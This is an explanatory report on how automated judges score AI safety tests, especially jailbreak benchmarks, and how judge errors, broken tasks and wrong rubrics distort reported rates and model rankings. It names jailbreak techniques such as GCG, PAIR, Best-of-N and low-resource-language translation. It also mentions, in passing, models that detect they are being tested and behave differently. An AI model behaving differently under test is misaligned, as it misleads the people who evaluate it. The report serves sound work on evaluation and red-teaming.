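# Judge error in AI safety evaluation: why automated scores can contradict transcripts

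## How does a model's behaviour become a safety score?

An AI safety evaluation tests how an AI model behaves, for example whether it will help with a crime when asked. The public usually sees the result as a percentage, and Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) that such scores shape decisions about release, funding and deployment. One percentage may summarise thousands of test runs, most of which no person has read. Instead, software reads the record of each run and labels it harmful or safe, pass or fail. Sometimes that verdict is wrong, meaning that a careful person reading the same record would reach the other one, and this is called judge error. A percentage built on wrong verdicts can misdescribe a model or put two models in the wrong order.

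### From prompt to percentage

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, defines a task as a single test with set inputs and success criteria. A transcript, which engineers also call a "log" or "trace", is the full record of one attempt at a task: the instructions, the model's messages, any visible reasoning, its calls to tools such as a web browser, and the tools' outputs. A judge is any automated method that turns a transcript, or the state of the environment when the run ends, into a verdict. The rubric is the written rule for deciding which verdict to give.

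*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) documents one pipeline from end to end. MLCommons is an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, and a jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards. The team wrote out 264 hazardous requests in plain language, 24 for each of eleven hazards such as violent crime and defamation. It sent each request to eight models, first in its plain form and then disguised with known jailbreak techniques. The models had no tools and replied only once, so each transcript is one prompt and one answer.

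The judge in this benchmark is a chain of language-model steps. It checks for a refusal, decodes the reply if the model answered in a cipher or another unusual format, and then scores the reply from 0 to 2 on two scales. The "legitimization" scale measures whether the reply treats the harmful act as acceptable, and the "enablement" scale measures whether it contains information that would materially help someone commit the act. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the verdict "violating".

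The last step is to average the judge's verdicts. The judge marked 11.08% of the 2,112 replies to undisguised requests (264 requests to each of eight models) as violating. Under the jailbreaks, the figure rose to 18.65%. Each figure is a reported rate, the share of runs that the judge marks positive. Jailbreak researchers call the rate under attack an attack success rate, and the equivalent in a test of ability is a pass rate.

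The final score also depends on how unreadable outputs and repeated attempts are counted. In Inspect, the open-source testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), answer-extracting scorers mark an answer incorrect if the tested model doesn't put it in the required form. If the judge's verdict is unreadable, Inspect leaves the run out of the average, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*. Repeated attempts matter for agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. An agent that succeeds three times in four has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and about a 42% chance of succeeding every time. Anthropic describes both measures, under the names pass@k and pass^k, and either can be reported as the headline score.

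### Four kinds of judge

The judge that takes the least compute is a keyword rule. The rule in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a reply as a successful jailbreak if it does not begin with an error or blocking message, has at least ten characters, and contains none of 30 refusal phrases. It needs only the text of the reply, and applying it to some 215,000 replies takes almost no compute. But it can easily miss a refusal that uses other words. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" in the transcripts of agents that had done unexpectedly badly at hacking exercises. When they read the transcripts, they found clear refusals without any obvious keyword.

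A program or unit test usually checks the result of the model's work and ignores what the model wrote about it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, runs a software project's own tests on the model's repair, which passes only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent may say at the end that it has booked the flight, but the program checks the database for a reservation. Checks like this are fast and repeatable, but they can reject a correct answer that comes in a form the programmer did not expect.

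Some judges are trained classifiers, which are language models trained on labelled examples to sort replies into harmful and safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) tested four judges of this general kind, including Llama Guard 3 and the classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. A classifier typically receives the request and the reply. Much of its rubric is implicit in the training labels, so an outsider cannot simply read it.

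The fourth kind is a general-purpose language model with grading instructions in its prompt, often called "LLM-as-a-judge". *JailMeter* (2026) describes it as the mainstream method in jailbreak research. One sample prompt in UK AISI's *model graded* documentation tests for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. It contains the user's question, the model's answer, and a short rule for marking the answer correct or incorrect. The prompt leaves out anything the model did between the question and the answer unless the designer adds it. A prompted model can apply a long and subtle rubric, but it may return different verdicts on the same transcript on different days.

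People used to do this work. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) notes that researchers have long regarded human verdicts as the gold standard, but human review is slow. At one minute per reply, a person would need about 3,600 hours, or nearly two working years, to read those 215,000 replies. Some attacks require far more reading. Schwinn and colleagues studied one that draws up to 10,000 replies for a single request. Their human readers labelled only replies that an automatic judge had already flagged, because labelling the rest would have used up the budget on obvious refusals.

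Automation also has the advantage that the same judge can apply the same criteria to every model. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published from 2018 to 2024. Human ratings were used in 13.0% of them and were the only method in 1.8%. Exact matching against a stored answer, the simplest kind of scoring program, was used in 81.3%, and language-model judges in 17.1%.

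### Two wrong verdicts, and how to count them

Suppose a test prompts a model to write a text message that tricks bank customers into giving up their passwords. Under the rubric, a reply is harmful if it contains material a fraudster could use. The judge is a keyword rule. Both replies below are invented.

One model's response begins, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with fraud." It then adds that staff training might call for a realistic example, and includes a polished message that is ready to send. The rule labels the response "safe" because it contains the words "I can't help".

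Another model begins its response, "Absolutely! Here is a foolproof plan." The plan is to think of a convincing message, send it to a lot of people and wait for them to answer. The response doesn't supply the message or any detail that the person asking did not already have. The rule labels it "harmful" because it contains no refusal phrase.

Maple and colleagues describe real replies that open with a refusal or a disclaimer and then advance the harmful aim, and others that sound cooperative but stay vague. Better judges than a keyword rule also make errors on these replies, for reasons involving tone, length and format as well as content.

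To measure how often a judge is wrong, researchers need reference labels, which are verdicts by careful human readers on the same transcripts. They then compare the judge's verdicts with these labels in a two-by-two table called a confusion matrix. "Positive" means that the counted behaviour occurred, which is bad in a misuse test but good in a coding test.

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares a keyword rule with the majority verdict of three expert readers on 100 replies. The paper gives percentages, but only one set of whole numbers fits them:

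| | Readers: harmful | Readers: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule: harmful | 33 | 33 | 66 |
| Keyword rule: safe | 5 | 29 | 34 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

Four rates come out of this table, and they differ in what they divide by.

- The **false positive rate** is the share of truly negative runs that the judge calls positive: 33 of 62, or 53.2%.
- The **miss rate** (or false negative rate) is the share of truly positive runs that the judge calls negative: 5 of 38, or 13.2%.
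- **Recall** is one minus the miss rate: 33 of 38, or 86.8%.
- **Precision** is the share of the judge's positives that are truly positive: 33 of 66, or 50%.

This judge catches most of the harmful replies, but half of its alarms are false. It reports a rate of 66%, while the true rate (the share of replies that are harmful by the reference labels) is 38%. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, was prompted to judge the same replies. It also missed five harmful replies but raised only 3 false alarms instead of 33, for a precision of about 92%. The two judges have the same recall, so recall alone doesn't show this difference in false alarms.

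A modern judge may not match GPT-4's figures. Maple and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 37.9% and a miss rate of 16.4% for the MLCommons judge, the best balance among the candidates they tried. They had tuned it to keep the miss rate low, accepting more false alarms, because they considered a missed harmful reply the more dangerous error.

### Misread runs, broken tasks and wrong rubrics

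A score can contradict a transcript even if the judge worked correctly. It helps to distinguish three faults, because each needs a different fix.

In a **judge fault**, the task and rubric are sound, but the judge misreads the run, as with the refusal followed by a ready-made scam message. Judges that are programs can also make this error. In CORE-Bench, agents try to reproduce the results of published research, and Anthropic reports that the benchmark's grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…".

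In a **task fault**, the test is broken. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that several of its tasks told agents to reach a stated score while the grading code required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them. The code read each result correctly, but the instructions were wrong. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed τ-Bench Airline, a simulated customer-service desk, and found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. Nine contradicted the airline policy the agent had to follow, eight gave ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing those tasks raised the share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 agents.

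In a **rubric fault**, the judge applies its rule correctly, but the rule measures the wrong thing. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the attack success rates in earlier jailbreak papers, partly because those papers define success differently. Some count any reply that isn't a refusal, while others require a substantive attempt at an answer or a reply that fulfils the harmful aim. A reply that promises a foolproof plan but gives no plan counts as a success under the loosest definition and a failure under the strictest.

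Even careful rubrics can give different verdicts on a reply like that. Schwinn and colleagues told their readers to judge intent and compliance, so malicious code counts as harmful even if it would not run. Under the MLCommons rules, the empty plan would score low on enablement, but its cheerful tone could plausibly score a 2 on legitimization, which would make the reply violating. That verdict is fair if the score is meant to show that the model has no reluctance, but misleading if it is used to claim that the model gives criminals useful help.

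In practice, the faults occur together. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, and Anthropic found rigid grading, ambiguous instructions and some tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly. After problems were fixed and the model was run with less restrictive software around it, it scored 95%. Kirgis and colleagues list an underestimate of 17% from over-strict grading alone, so grading probably explains only part of the increase.

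Comparing a judge's verdicts with human labels is a good way to find faults in the judge, but it can miss faults in the rubric, because people who carefully apply a wrong rule will agree with a judge that applies the same rule.

### What it means for a score to be valid

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim drawn from it, so the same 18.65% can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Bean and colleagues describe a chain that runs from the phenomenon people care about to a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim based on the result. For a jailbreak benchmark, the phenomenon might be resistance to misuse, the task a set of disguised requests, the metric the share of violating replies, and the claim that one model is safer than another.

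**Construct validity** asks whether the test measures the concept named in the claim. Faults in the rubric reduce it. It is hard to establish for safety, partly because the concept is difficult to define. Bean and colleagues single out harmlessness as a phenomenon with a contested definition. Only 53.4% of the papers they reviewed offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, warns that the decision to automate pushes designers towards whatever a machine can easily score.

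A score has **internal validity** if it reflects what the model did or can do within the test. Faults in the judge or the task can undermine this. The score has **external validity** if the result carries over to real use. A test with a perfect judge can still lack external validity, for instance if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

Which of these terms applies to a problem depends on the claim being made. Kirgis and colleagues describe a hacking test that stops the agent when it reaches its token limit. If the claim is about the agent's general ability to attack computers, the cut-off undermines internal validity. If the claim is only about that agent with that limit, the measurement is sound, but it may not generalise to attackers with a higher limit.

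A repeatable score is not necessarily valid. A benchmark can return the same score every time while missing much of what it is meant to measure, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) observes. A keyword rule is the extreme case, because it always gives the same result for the same text. Strength in one kind of validity also does not make up for weakness in another. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which rates studies of whether AI systems might escape human control, classes a claim as speculative if the evidence is insufficient on any single dimension of validity. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now uses the same terms, requiring model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

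## How far can a judge's errors move a reported rate?

A judge that is right about nine transcripts in ten can still report a rate nearly six times the true rate, or rank two models in the wrong order. The effect of its errors depends mostly on how common the counted behaviour is.

### Where the positives come from

For example, a judge with a false positive rate of 10% and a miss rate of 15% scores 1,000 transcripts, half of them truly harmful. It would flag 425 of the 500 harmful transcripts and 50 of the 500 harmless ones. Those 475 positives give a reported rate of 47.5%, against a true rate of 50%. The judge would make 125 mistakes, but the 75 misses and 50 false alarms largely offset each other.

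Every positive verdict is either a truly positive run that the judge caught or a truly negative run that it misread. So:

reported rate = (1 − miss rate) × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, derive this equation for attack success rates. It holds for any judge and any behaviour, provided that the error rates are the ones the judge has on these particular transcripts. For the same judge it gives:

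| True rate | Reported rate | Share of positives that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| 2% | 11.5% | 14.8% |
| 10% | 17.5% | 48.6% |
| 40% | 40.0% | 85.0% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 89.5% |
| 90% | 77.5% | 98.7% |

With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 15%, the reported rate ranges from 10% for a model that never misbehaves to 85% for one that always does. The two kinds of error cancel when the true rate equals the false positive rate divided by the sum of both error rates, which here is 0.10 / 0.25, or 40%. The reported rate is then correct, although about one verdict in eight is wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge inflates rates below the point where the errors cancel and deflates rates above it.

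### Why rare behaviour is the bad case

Now suppose that only 20 of the 1,000 transcripts are harmful. The judge catches 17 of them but also flags 98 of the 980 harmless ones. The reported rate is therefore 11.5% instead of 2%, and someone who read the flagged transcripts would find that about one in seven is harmful.

Harmful runs are often far outnumbered by harmless ones in safety tests, because the tests search for behaviour that developers have trained the model to avoid. A small error rate on the harmless runs therefore produces most of the positives. Progress also becomes hard to see. If the developer halves the true rate from 2% to 1%, the reported rate falls only from 11.5% to 10.75%.

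When violations are rare, false alarms distort the measured rate much more than misses do. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, estimate how often Pinterest users see content that breaks the site's rules. They calculate that if the true rate is 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% roughly doubles the measured rate. Missing a tenth of the violations lowers it by only a tenth. They therefore tune their labelling prompt for few false positives, subject to a minimum recall. Maple and colleagues made the opposite choice for the MLCommons judge, which can greatly inflate the measured rate of something rare.

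Precision can fall to a few percent, as in an example from outside safety. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests language models that check reference lists for bad citations. If 2% of the entries are bad, it puts the precision of GPT-5.1, an earlier OpenAI model, at 4.0%, or about 24 false alarms in every 25 flags. By the formula, the model was only about twice as likely to flag a bad entry as a good one.

Published violation rates can be far below 2%. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the outputs of its GPT-5.4 Thinking model would not violate its harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless output in 2,000 would report 50 per 100,000 even if there were no violations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for the same model,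 using a language model to supply all the labels. Over three model releases, the forecasts correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale) with the rates later measured in real traffic. But the same graders supplied the labels for both the forecasts and the measured rates, so a steady false positive rate would raise both. The researchers warn that their measurement procedures may be imperfect.

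A judge that reports a very low rate cannot be raising many false alarms, but it could still be missing almost every real case. This applies to one behaviour with a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of transaction-handling agents that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns and reported no failures at all on part of the data. A reported rate of 0% from such a judge puts no upper limit on the true rate until people have read some of the transcripts.

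### When two models are compared

Suppose model A misbehaves in 5% of runs and model B in 8%, so A is safer. The judge misses 10% of the bad runs from each model. It also wrongly flags 10% of A's harmless runs, compared with 2% of B's, because A often discusses a harmful request at length before declining it. Model A's reported rate is 0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 95%, or 14%. Model B's is 0.90 × 8% + 0.02 × 92%, or about 9%, so A looks less safe than B. If B's false positive rate stays at 2%, any false positive rate above about 4.8% for A would reverse the order.

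If both error rates are the same for both models, the order survives. Subtracting one model's equation from the other's gives:

reported gap = (1 − miss rate − false positive rate) × true gap

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) use this in *Balanced Accuracy* to argue that the quantity in brackets is the right measure of a judge used to compare models. For the judge with error rates of 10% and 15%, it is 0.75, so a true gap of four percentage points appears as three. The smaller gap has the same sign as the true one but takes more runs to detect.

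The better judge for comparing two models can be the less accurate one for estimating a violation rate. Collot and colleagues tested two safety judges on the same 1,000 labelled examples, of which 83 were violations. The first judge flagged 196 examples, 63 of them correctly, and the second flagged 116, 47 of them correctly. The second judge's rate of 11.6% was closer to the true rate of 8.3% than the first judge's 19.6%. But if each judge's error rates stay the same from model to model, the first would preserve 61% of a true gap between two models' violation rates, and the second only 49%.

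That assumption often fails. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which judge errors reversed the ranking of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but according to the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, it was 12.7 points less accurate. A second judge made nearly the same mistake. Both judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Qwen. The test measured knowledge rather than safety, but the same arithmetic applies to safety evaluations.

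A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still distort their reported rates by different amounts. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which both systems have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the reported rates are 46% and 60%. It follows that the judge misses 24% of the first system's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones. For the second system, it misses 10% and wrongly flags 30%.

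A judge's error rate differs between models because models write differently and make different mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues point to a jailbreak study in which both judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1, an old Anthropic model, for harmful compliance. The judges rarely made this mistake with other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges tend to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own provider, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given too. But the direction of the error is hard to predict. For example, Fiedler's second judge, Gemma 4, underrated Gemma 3, a model from the same family.

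A single judge's error rates depend on the mix of replies it grades. Human reviewers measured a false positive rate of 37.9% for the MLCommons judge, but the judge labeled only 11.08% of replies to undisguised requests as violating. According to the formula, its false positive rate on those replies can't be above about 11%, so the 37.9% rate can't apply to them.

Comparisons between attacks have the same weakness. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks against three models. One attack translates the harmful request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. It ranked first under a keyword rule, with a success rate of 96.0%, and last under a prompted language model, with 2.7%. The researchers note that disagreement alone does not show which judge is wrong. But 31 of the 50 final replies they reviewed from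 one model only translated the request back into English, which the keyword rule counts as a success.

### One positive among many tries

Many jailbreak tests send each request repeatedly and count the attack as successful if the judge flags any of the replies, which gives the judge many chances to record a false success. Suppose a model safely refuses a request 100 times, and the judge has a 1% false positive rate. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 100 right is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the test records a false success about 63% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that the figure is 39.5% with 50 tries.

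With 10,000 tries per request on a model that never produces a harmful reply, the judge can wrongly flag at most about one reply in 200,000 if false successes are to stay below 5% of requests. Checking a few hundred replies is not enough to establish an error rate that low.

This calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent, but a judge that misreads a refusal once may well misread it every time. In the extreme case, the judge always misreads refusals to 1% of the requests and never misreads the others. Its false positive rate is still 1%, but 100 tries per request produce false successes on only 1% of requests. For real judges, that share is probably between 1% and 63%.

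Drawing more replies per request can raise the reported success rate through real model failures as well as judge errors, and the final count cannot separate them. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2, an old Meta model, 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak. In their main benchmark, these plain requests had a success rate of 0% under both the keyword rule and the prompted judge. When they drew 100 replies per request, the rate rose to 100% under the keyword rule and 50% under the prompted judge. Some of the replies were incoherent or off topic. Since nobody had measured the prompted judge's accuracy, it is unclear how much of the 50% was real.

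Evidence is mixed on how much false positives inflate the success rates of attacks that get many tries. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with up to 10,000 tries had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers discounted it for false positives. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that repeated sampling was often less affected by false positives than a single try. Most of the successful runs contained several harmful replies, so they would still count as successes if one reply had been misjudged. The inflation should therefore be worst for models that rarely produce harmful replies, which are the most important ones to measure well in a safety test.

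### More runs do not remove the error

Any finite test has sampling noise, so another set of runs would give a slightly different score. An ordinary 95% confidence interval describes this noise and narrows as the number of runs grows. Bias is the gap between the true rate and the rate the judge would report after infinitely many runs, so extra runs don't change it.

Model B has a true rate of 8% and an expected reported rate of 9.04%. If a test of 1,000 runs reports 9.04%, the 95% confidence interval is about 7.3% to 10.8%, which includes the true rate. With 10,000 runs and the same reported rate, the interval narrows to about 8.5% to 9.6% and excludes the true rate, because more runs reduce sampling error but don't correct the judge's errors.

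The reversed ranking becomes more convincing in the same way. With 1,000 runs each, the interval for model A is about 11.8% to 16.2%, entirely above model B's, so a standard significance test would wrongly indicate that model A, the safer model, is worse. This happened in Fiedler's biology comparison, where the interval for the difference ran from −17.3 to −7.9 points although the true difference was +4.8.

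Lee and colleagues explain that the standard methods for putting error bars on benchmark scores don't account for judge error, because they treat the judge's labels as true. Accounting for it would require evidence from labelled transcripts about how often the judge is wrong.

Judge error is most serious when a score decides whether a model passes. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) show in *Noisy but Valid* that a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a safety limit must adjust the limit for judge error, using the same formula as for the score. If the judge has a false-alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 15%, a limit of 5% on the true rate corresponds to 13.75% on the reported rate, before any allowance for uncertainty. An evaluator who compared the raw score with 5% would expect even a perfect model to fail. Misses are more dangerous than false alarms because they can let an unsafe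 model pass. If a judge raises no false alarms but catches only a fifth of failures, a model that fails in 20% of runs will score about 4% and pass.

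## How often do judges of harmful replies disagree with human readers?

In published studies, judges agree with human readers about harmful replies anywhere from 45% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin, to about 95%. Some judges are better than others, but much of the variation comes from which replies the researchers gave people to read.

### The first validations

The classifier from *HarmBench* (2024) set the early standard. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 13B to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts on replies to harmful requests, then compared it with human labels on about 600 replies from many models and attacks. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 93.2% of the replies, compared with 88.4% for a GPT-4 prompt from an earlier jailbreak paper, 69.9% for a keyword rule and 66.9% for the original Llama Guard.

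The 93.2% was measured on replies that had guided the classifier's development. The team adjusted its GPT-4 prompt until it agreed well with the human labels on those replies, then trained the classifier on that prompt's verdicts over 15 rounds, during which its accuracy on the same replies rose. The replies came in pairs, one that the classifier had flagged and one that it had passed, so roughly half the sample was harmful, whatever the proportion in real tests. The team also tested the classifier on three kinds of difficult reply, including refusals that go on to give the harmful content, and it got 95.7% of them right on average.

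In the same month, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) argued in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that many successes reported in jailbreak papers were empty. One paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly's team tried to reproduce this, the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent, and the full version of some supposed bomb instructions contained nothing anyone could act on.

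In one study, five paid raters scored 1,361 replies from four models under 17 jailbreaks, and the median of their scores served as the human score for each reply. On a scale from 0 to 1, a keyword rule scored replies an average of 0.48 higher than the human raters did. Four prompted judges from earlier work scored them between 0.15 and 0.35 higher on average. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the keyword rule also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the opposite order from the human raters, with a correlation of −0.39 between the two rankings.

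Souly and colleagues traced part of the problem to the jailbreaks. They applied 37 of them to Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that were best at getting past other models' refusals tended to make Dolphin's answers worse, and they also lowered GPT-4o's scores on ordinary exam questions. A jailbreak that confuses a model enough to stop it refusing can also leave it unable to answer well, and a judge that only checks for refusals then counts the poor answer as a success.

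HarmBench's classifier (+0.013) and the team's own StrongREJECT judge (+0.012) had almost no average bias in this test. The StrongREJECT judge is a prompted model that scores how specific and convincing a reply is and gives refusals zero. The published error figures imply that people gave about three quarters of the replies a score of exactly zero. The HarmBench classifier's average error was 0.24 on the remaining quarter, where people saw at least some harm, but 0.09 over all replies, mostly because the harmless replies lowered the average.

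### The coin-flip audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety* is the largest human check of these judges so far, and the harshest. Schwinn and colleagues drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench and sent them to four open-weight models, from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen 3 32B. They used five attacks:

- the plain request, sampled repeatedly;
- GCG, which appends a string of characters chosen by an optimiser;
- a variant of GCG that uses a judge's score to guide the optimiser;
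- PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request;
- Best-of-N, which sends up to 10,000 randomly garbled copies of the request.

StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge then scored every reply, and people read only those that scored above 0.5. They labelled 6,642 replies in total, of which the team labelled 2,370 and hired labellers did the other 4,272. They used a five-point scale from explicit refusal to full compliance, and a rating of 3 or higher counted as harmful. When the team rechecked 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, it agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless verdicts.

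The researchers tested four more judges against these labels: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. For the main comparison, they cut the data to 2,746 replies, half harmful and half harmless for each pairing of model and attack, so that guessing would score 50%. The paper gives average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's.

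A badly placed cut-off between "safe" and "harmful" was not the cause. The researchers also measured how often JailJudge scores a randomly chosen harmful reply higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which doesn't depend on any cut-off. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate ranged from 48% to 64% depending on the attack, while guessing would give 50%.

The errors were also large enough to change the ranking of the attacks. Schwinn and colleagues discounted the false positives by multiplying each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged replies that people had called harmful, and Best-of-N fell from first place to last. This correction is rough because it treats every success as depending on a single flagged reply, when a request with several flagged replies has several chances of including one that is actually harmful.

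### What the audit can support

Nobody read the replies that StrongREJECT scored as harmless, so this study cannot measure how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed. It also means that StrongREJECT had wrongly scored every harmless reply in the sample as harmful.

In an invented example, a second judge catches 85% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, so it is right 87.5% of the time on a balanced sample. Among replies that the first judge flagged, the second might wrongly flag 70% of the harmless ones if similar things mislead both judges. If it still caught 85% of the harmful ones, its accuracy on a balanced sample of these flagged replies would be only 57.5%, although the judge has not changed.

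The paper's data suggest that judges share their errors to this degree. The researchers held out one judge, selected the replies that all the other judges got wrong, and checked how often the held-out judge was right. One judge was right on 59% of the full set but only 30% of these replies. For several of the 100 requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and still mostly wrong.

The paper has probably swapped two percentages. It reports 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the sample and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 out of 6,642 is 22%. It also reports that the number of replies falls steadily from score 1 to score 5, which could not happen if scores 3 to 5 made up 78%. If the percentages were swapped, people rejected nearly four out of five of StrongREJECT's flags.

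This does not contradict the same approach's having almost no bias in 2024, because even a small false positive rate produces many false flags when each request is tried thousands of times.

Different rubrics may explain part of the disagreement. The readers scored willingness, whereas StrongREJECT scores how specific and convincing the content is. That difference can't account for the HarmBench classifier's results, because its rubric also counts a reply as harmful if the model clearly tried. Scores of 2 and 3 also fall on opposite sides of the readers' scale but differ only slightly. A 2 seems to engage but redirects or gives incomplete information, while a 3 gives some relevant information with caveats or incomplete instructions.

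The coin-flip result is valid for a hard subset of replies, which came from fairly small models, mostly under heavy attack, and had already been flagged by one judge. All four judges tested are specialised classifiers, not frontier models. The result is a good reason not to rely on a second classifier of this type to remove the first one's false positives, but it is weak evidence that such judges perform no better than chance on an ordinary test run.

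*Escaping Alignment* (2026) covers some of what the audit left out, because its human readers also checked replies that the judges had passed. The study ran Best-of-N on a small Qwen model and collected four million replies. A judge called Granite flagged about 174,000 of them, and a hand-labelled sample indicates that only 14% of those were harmful. Of the replies the HarmBench classifier flagged, 79% were harmful, far more than the audit's coin-flip result would suggest. But HarmBench also missed more of the harmful replies. It found 30% of those that at least one judge caught, while Granite found 85%.

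People read 96 of the roughly 3.8 million replies that both judges passed and found three harmful. If the 96 are typical, about 120,000 harmful replies got past both judges, roughly four times the 29,000 or so that at least one of them caught. Three replies are a weak basis for this estimate, and the readers counted partial or degraded answers as harmful. Still, even a rate of 1% would mean that the judges missed more harmful replies than they caught.

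### One classifier, five samples

Since several teams have tested the HarmBench classifier, it is possible to hold the judge fixed and see what the choice of replies does.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) reran it on 596 replies from the original validation set. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) used 400 replies from four older models under five attacks, including ordinary refusals. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sampled from ten experiments, four of which the researchers picked because the automated labels looked doubtful.

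| Study | Replies that people read | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | About 600, used while developing the classifier | 93.2% |
| Gao | 596 from the same set | 90.1% |
| Mu | 400, refusals included | 88.3% |
| *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* | Weighted towards doubtful verdicts | 82.0% |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Flagged by another judge, then balanced | 45% and 58% (plain requests, two models) |

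Agreement between judges and human readers falls as the sample includes a larger share of replies that are hard for judges to score. The models and attacks also differ between the rows, so the selection of replies may not explain the whole drop, but it probably explains some of it.

Removing refusals, which are easy to judge, does not by itself bring judges' agreement with people down to near chance. Mu also tested six judging methods on 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, none of them a refusal. The best method, JADES, breaks the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with people on 95.2% of these replies, and StrongREJECT agreed on 93.0%. The sample with near-chance agreement differed in that a judge had flagged every reply in it.

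Those high percentages slightly overstate how well the judges perform. People called only 73 of the 330 replies harmful, so a judge that labelled every reply safe would have scored 78%. The prompted judge from JailbreakBench, another standard test, scored 85.5%. It flagged 85 replies, of which 55 were harmful and 30 were not, and it missed 18 harmful ones. The two kinds of error happen to nearly cancel, so its reported rate of 26% is close to the 22% that people labelled harmful.

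Mu ran all the prompted methods on the same underlying model, so the gaps between them come from the procedure. Methods that split the judgement into steps beat the one that asks for a single overall verdict. JADES and JailMeter each introduced one of the two datasets, which could have favoured their own methods. But JADES also won on JailMeter's dataset, which makes that a less likely explanation.

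### Small judges that miss most of the harm

The prompted judges of 2024 mostly counted too many replies as harmful. Gao found that three small open models, which researchers can run for free, counted too few when given a short prompt asking whether the reply complied with the harmful request.

Gao reports precision and recall, which can be used to calculate the rate of harmful replies each judge's scores would have given. For example, Qwen2.5-7B correctly flagged 47 harmful replies with a recall of 17.4%, so people must have called about 270 of the 596 replies harmful. Its precision was 94%, so it flagged about 50 replies in total. The same steps give the other rows.

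| Who decided | Replies called harmful, of 596 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | 270 | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 315 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 216 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 3% |

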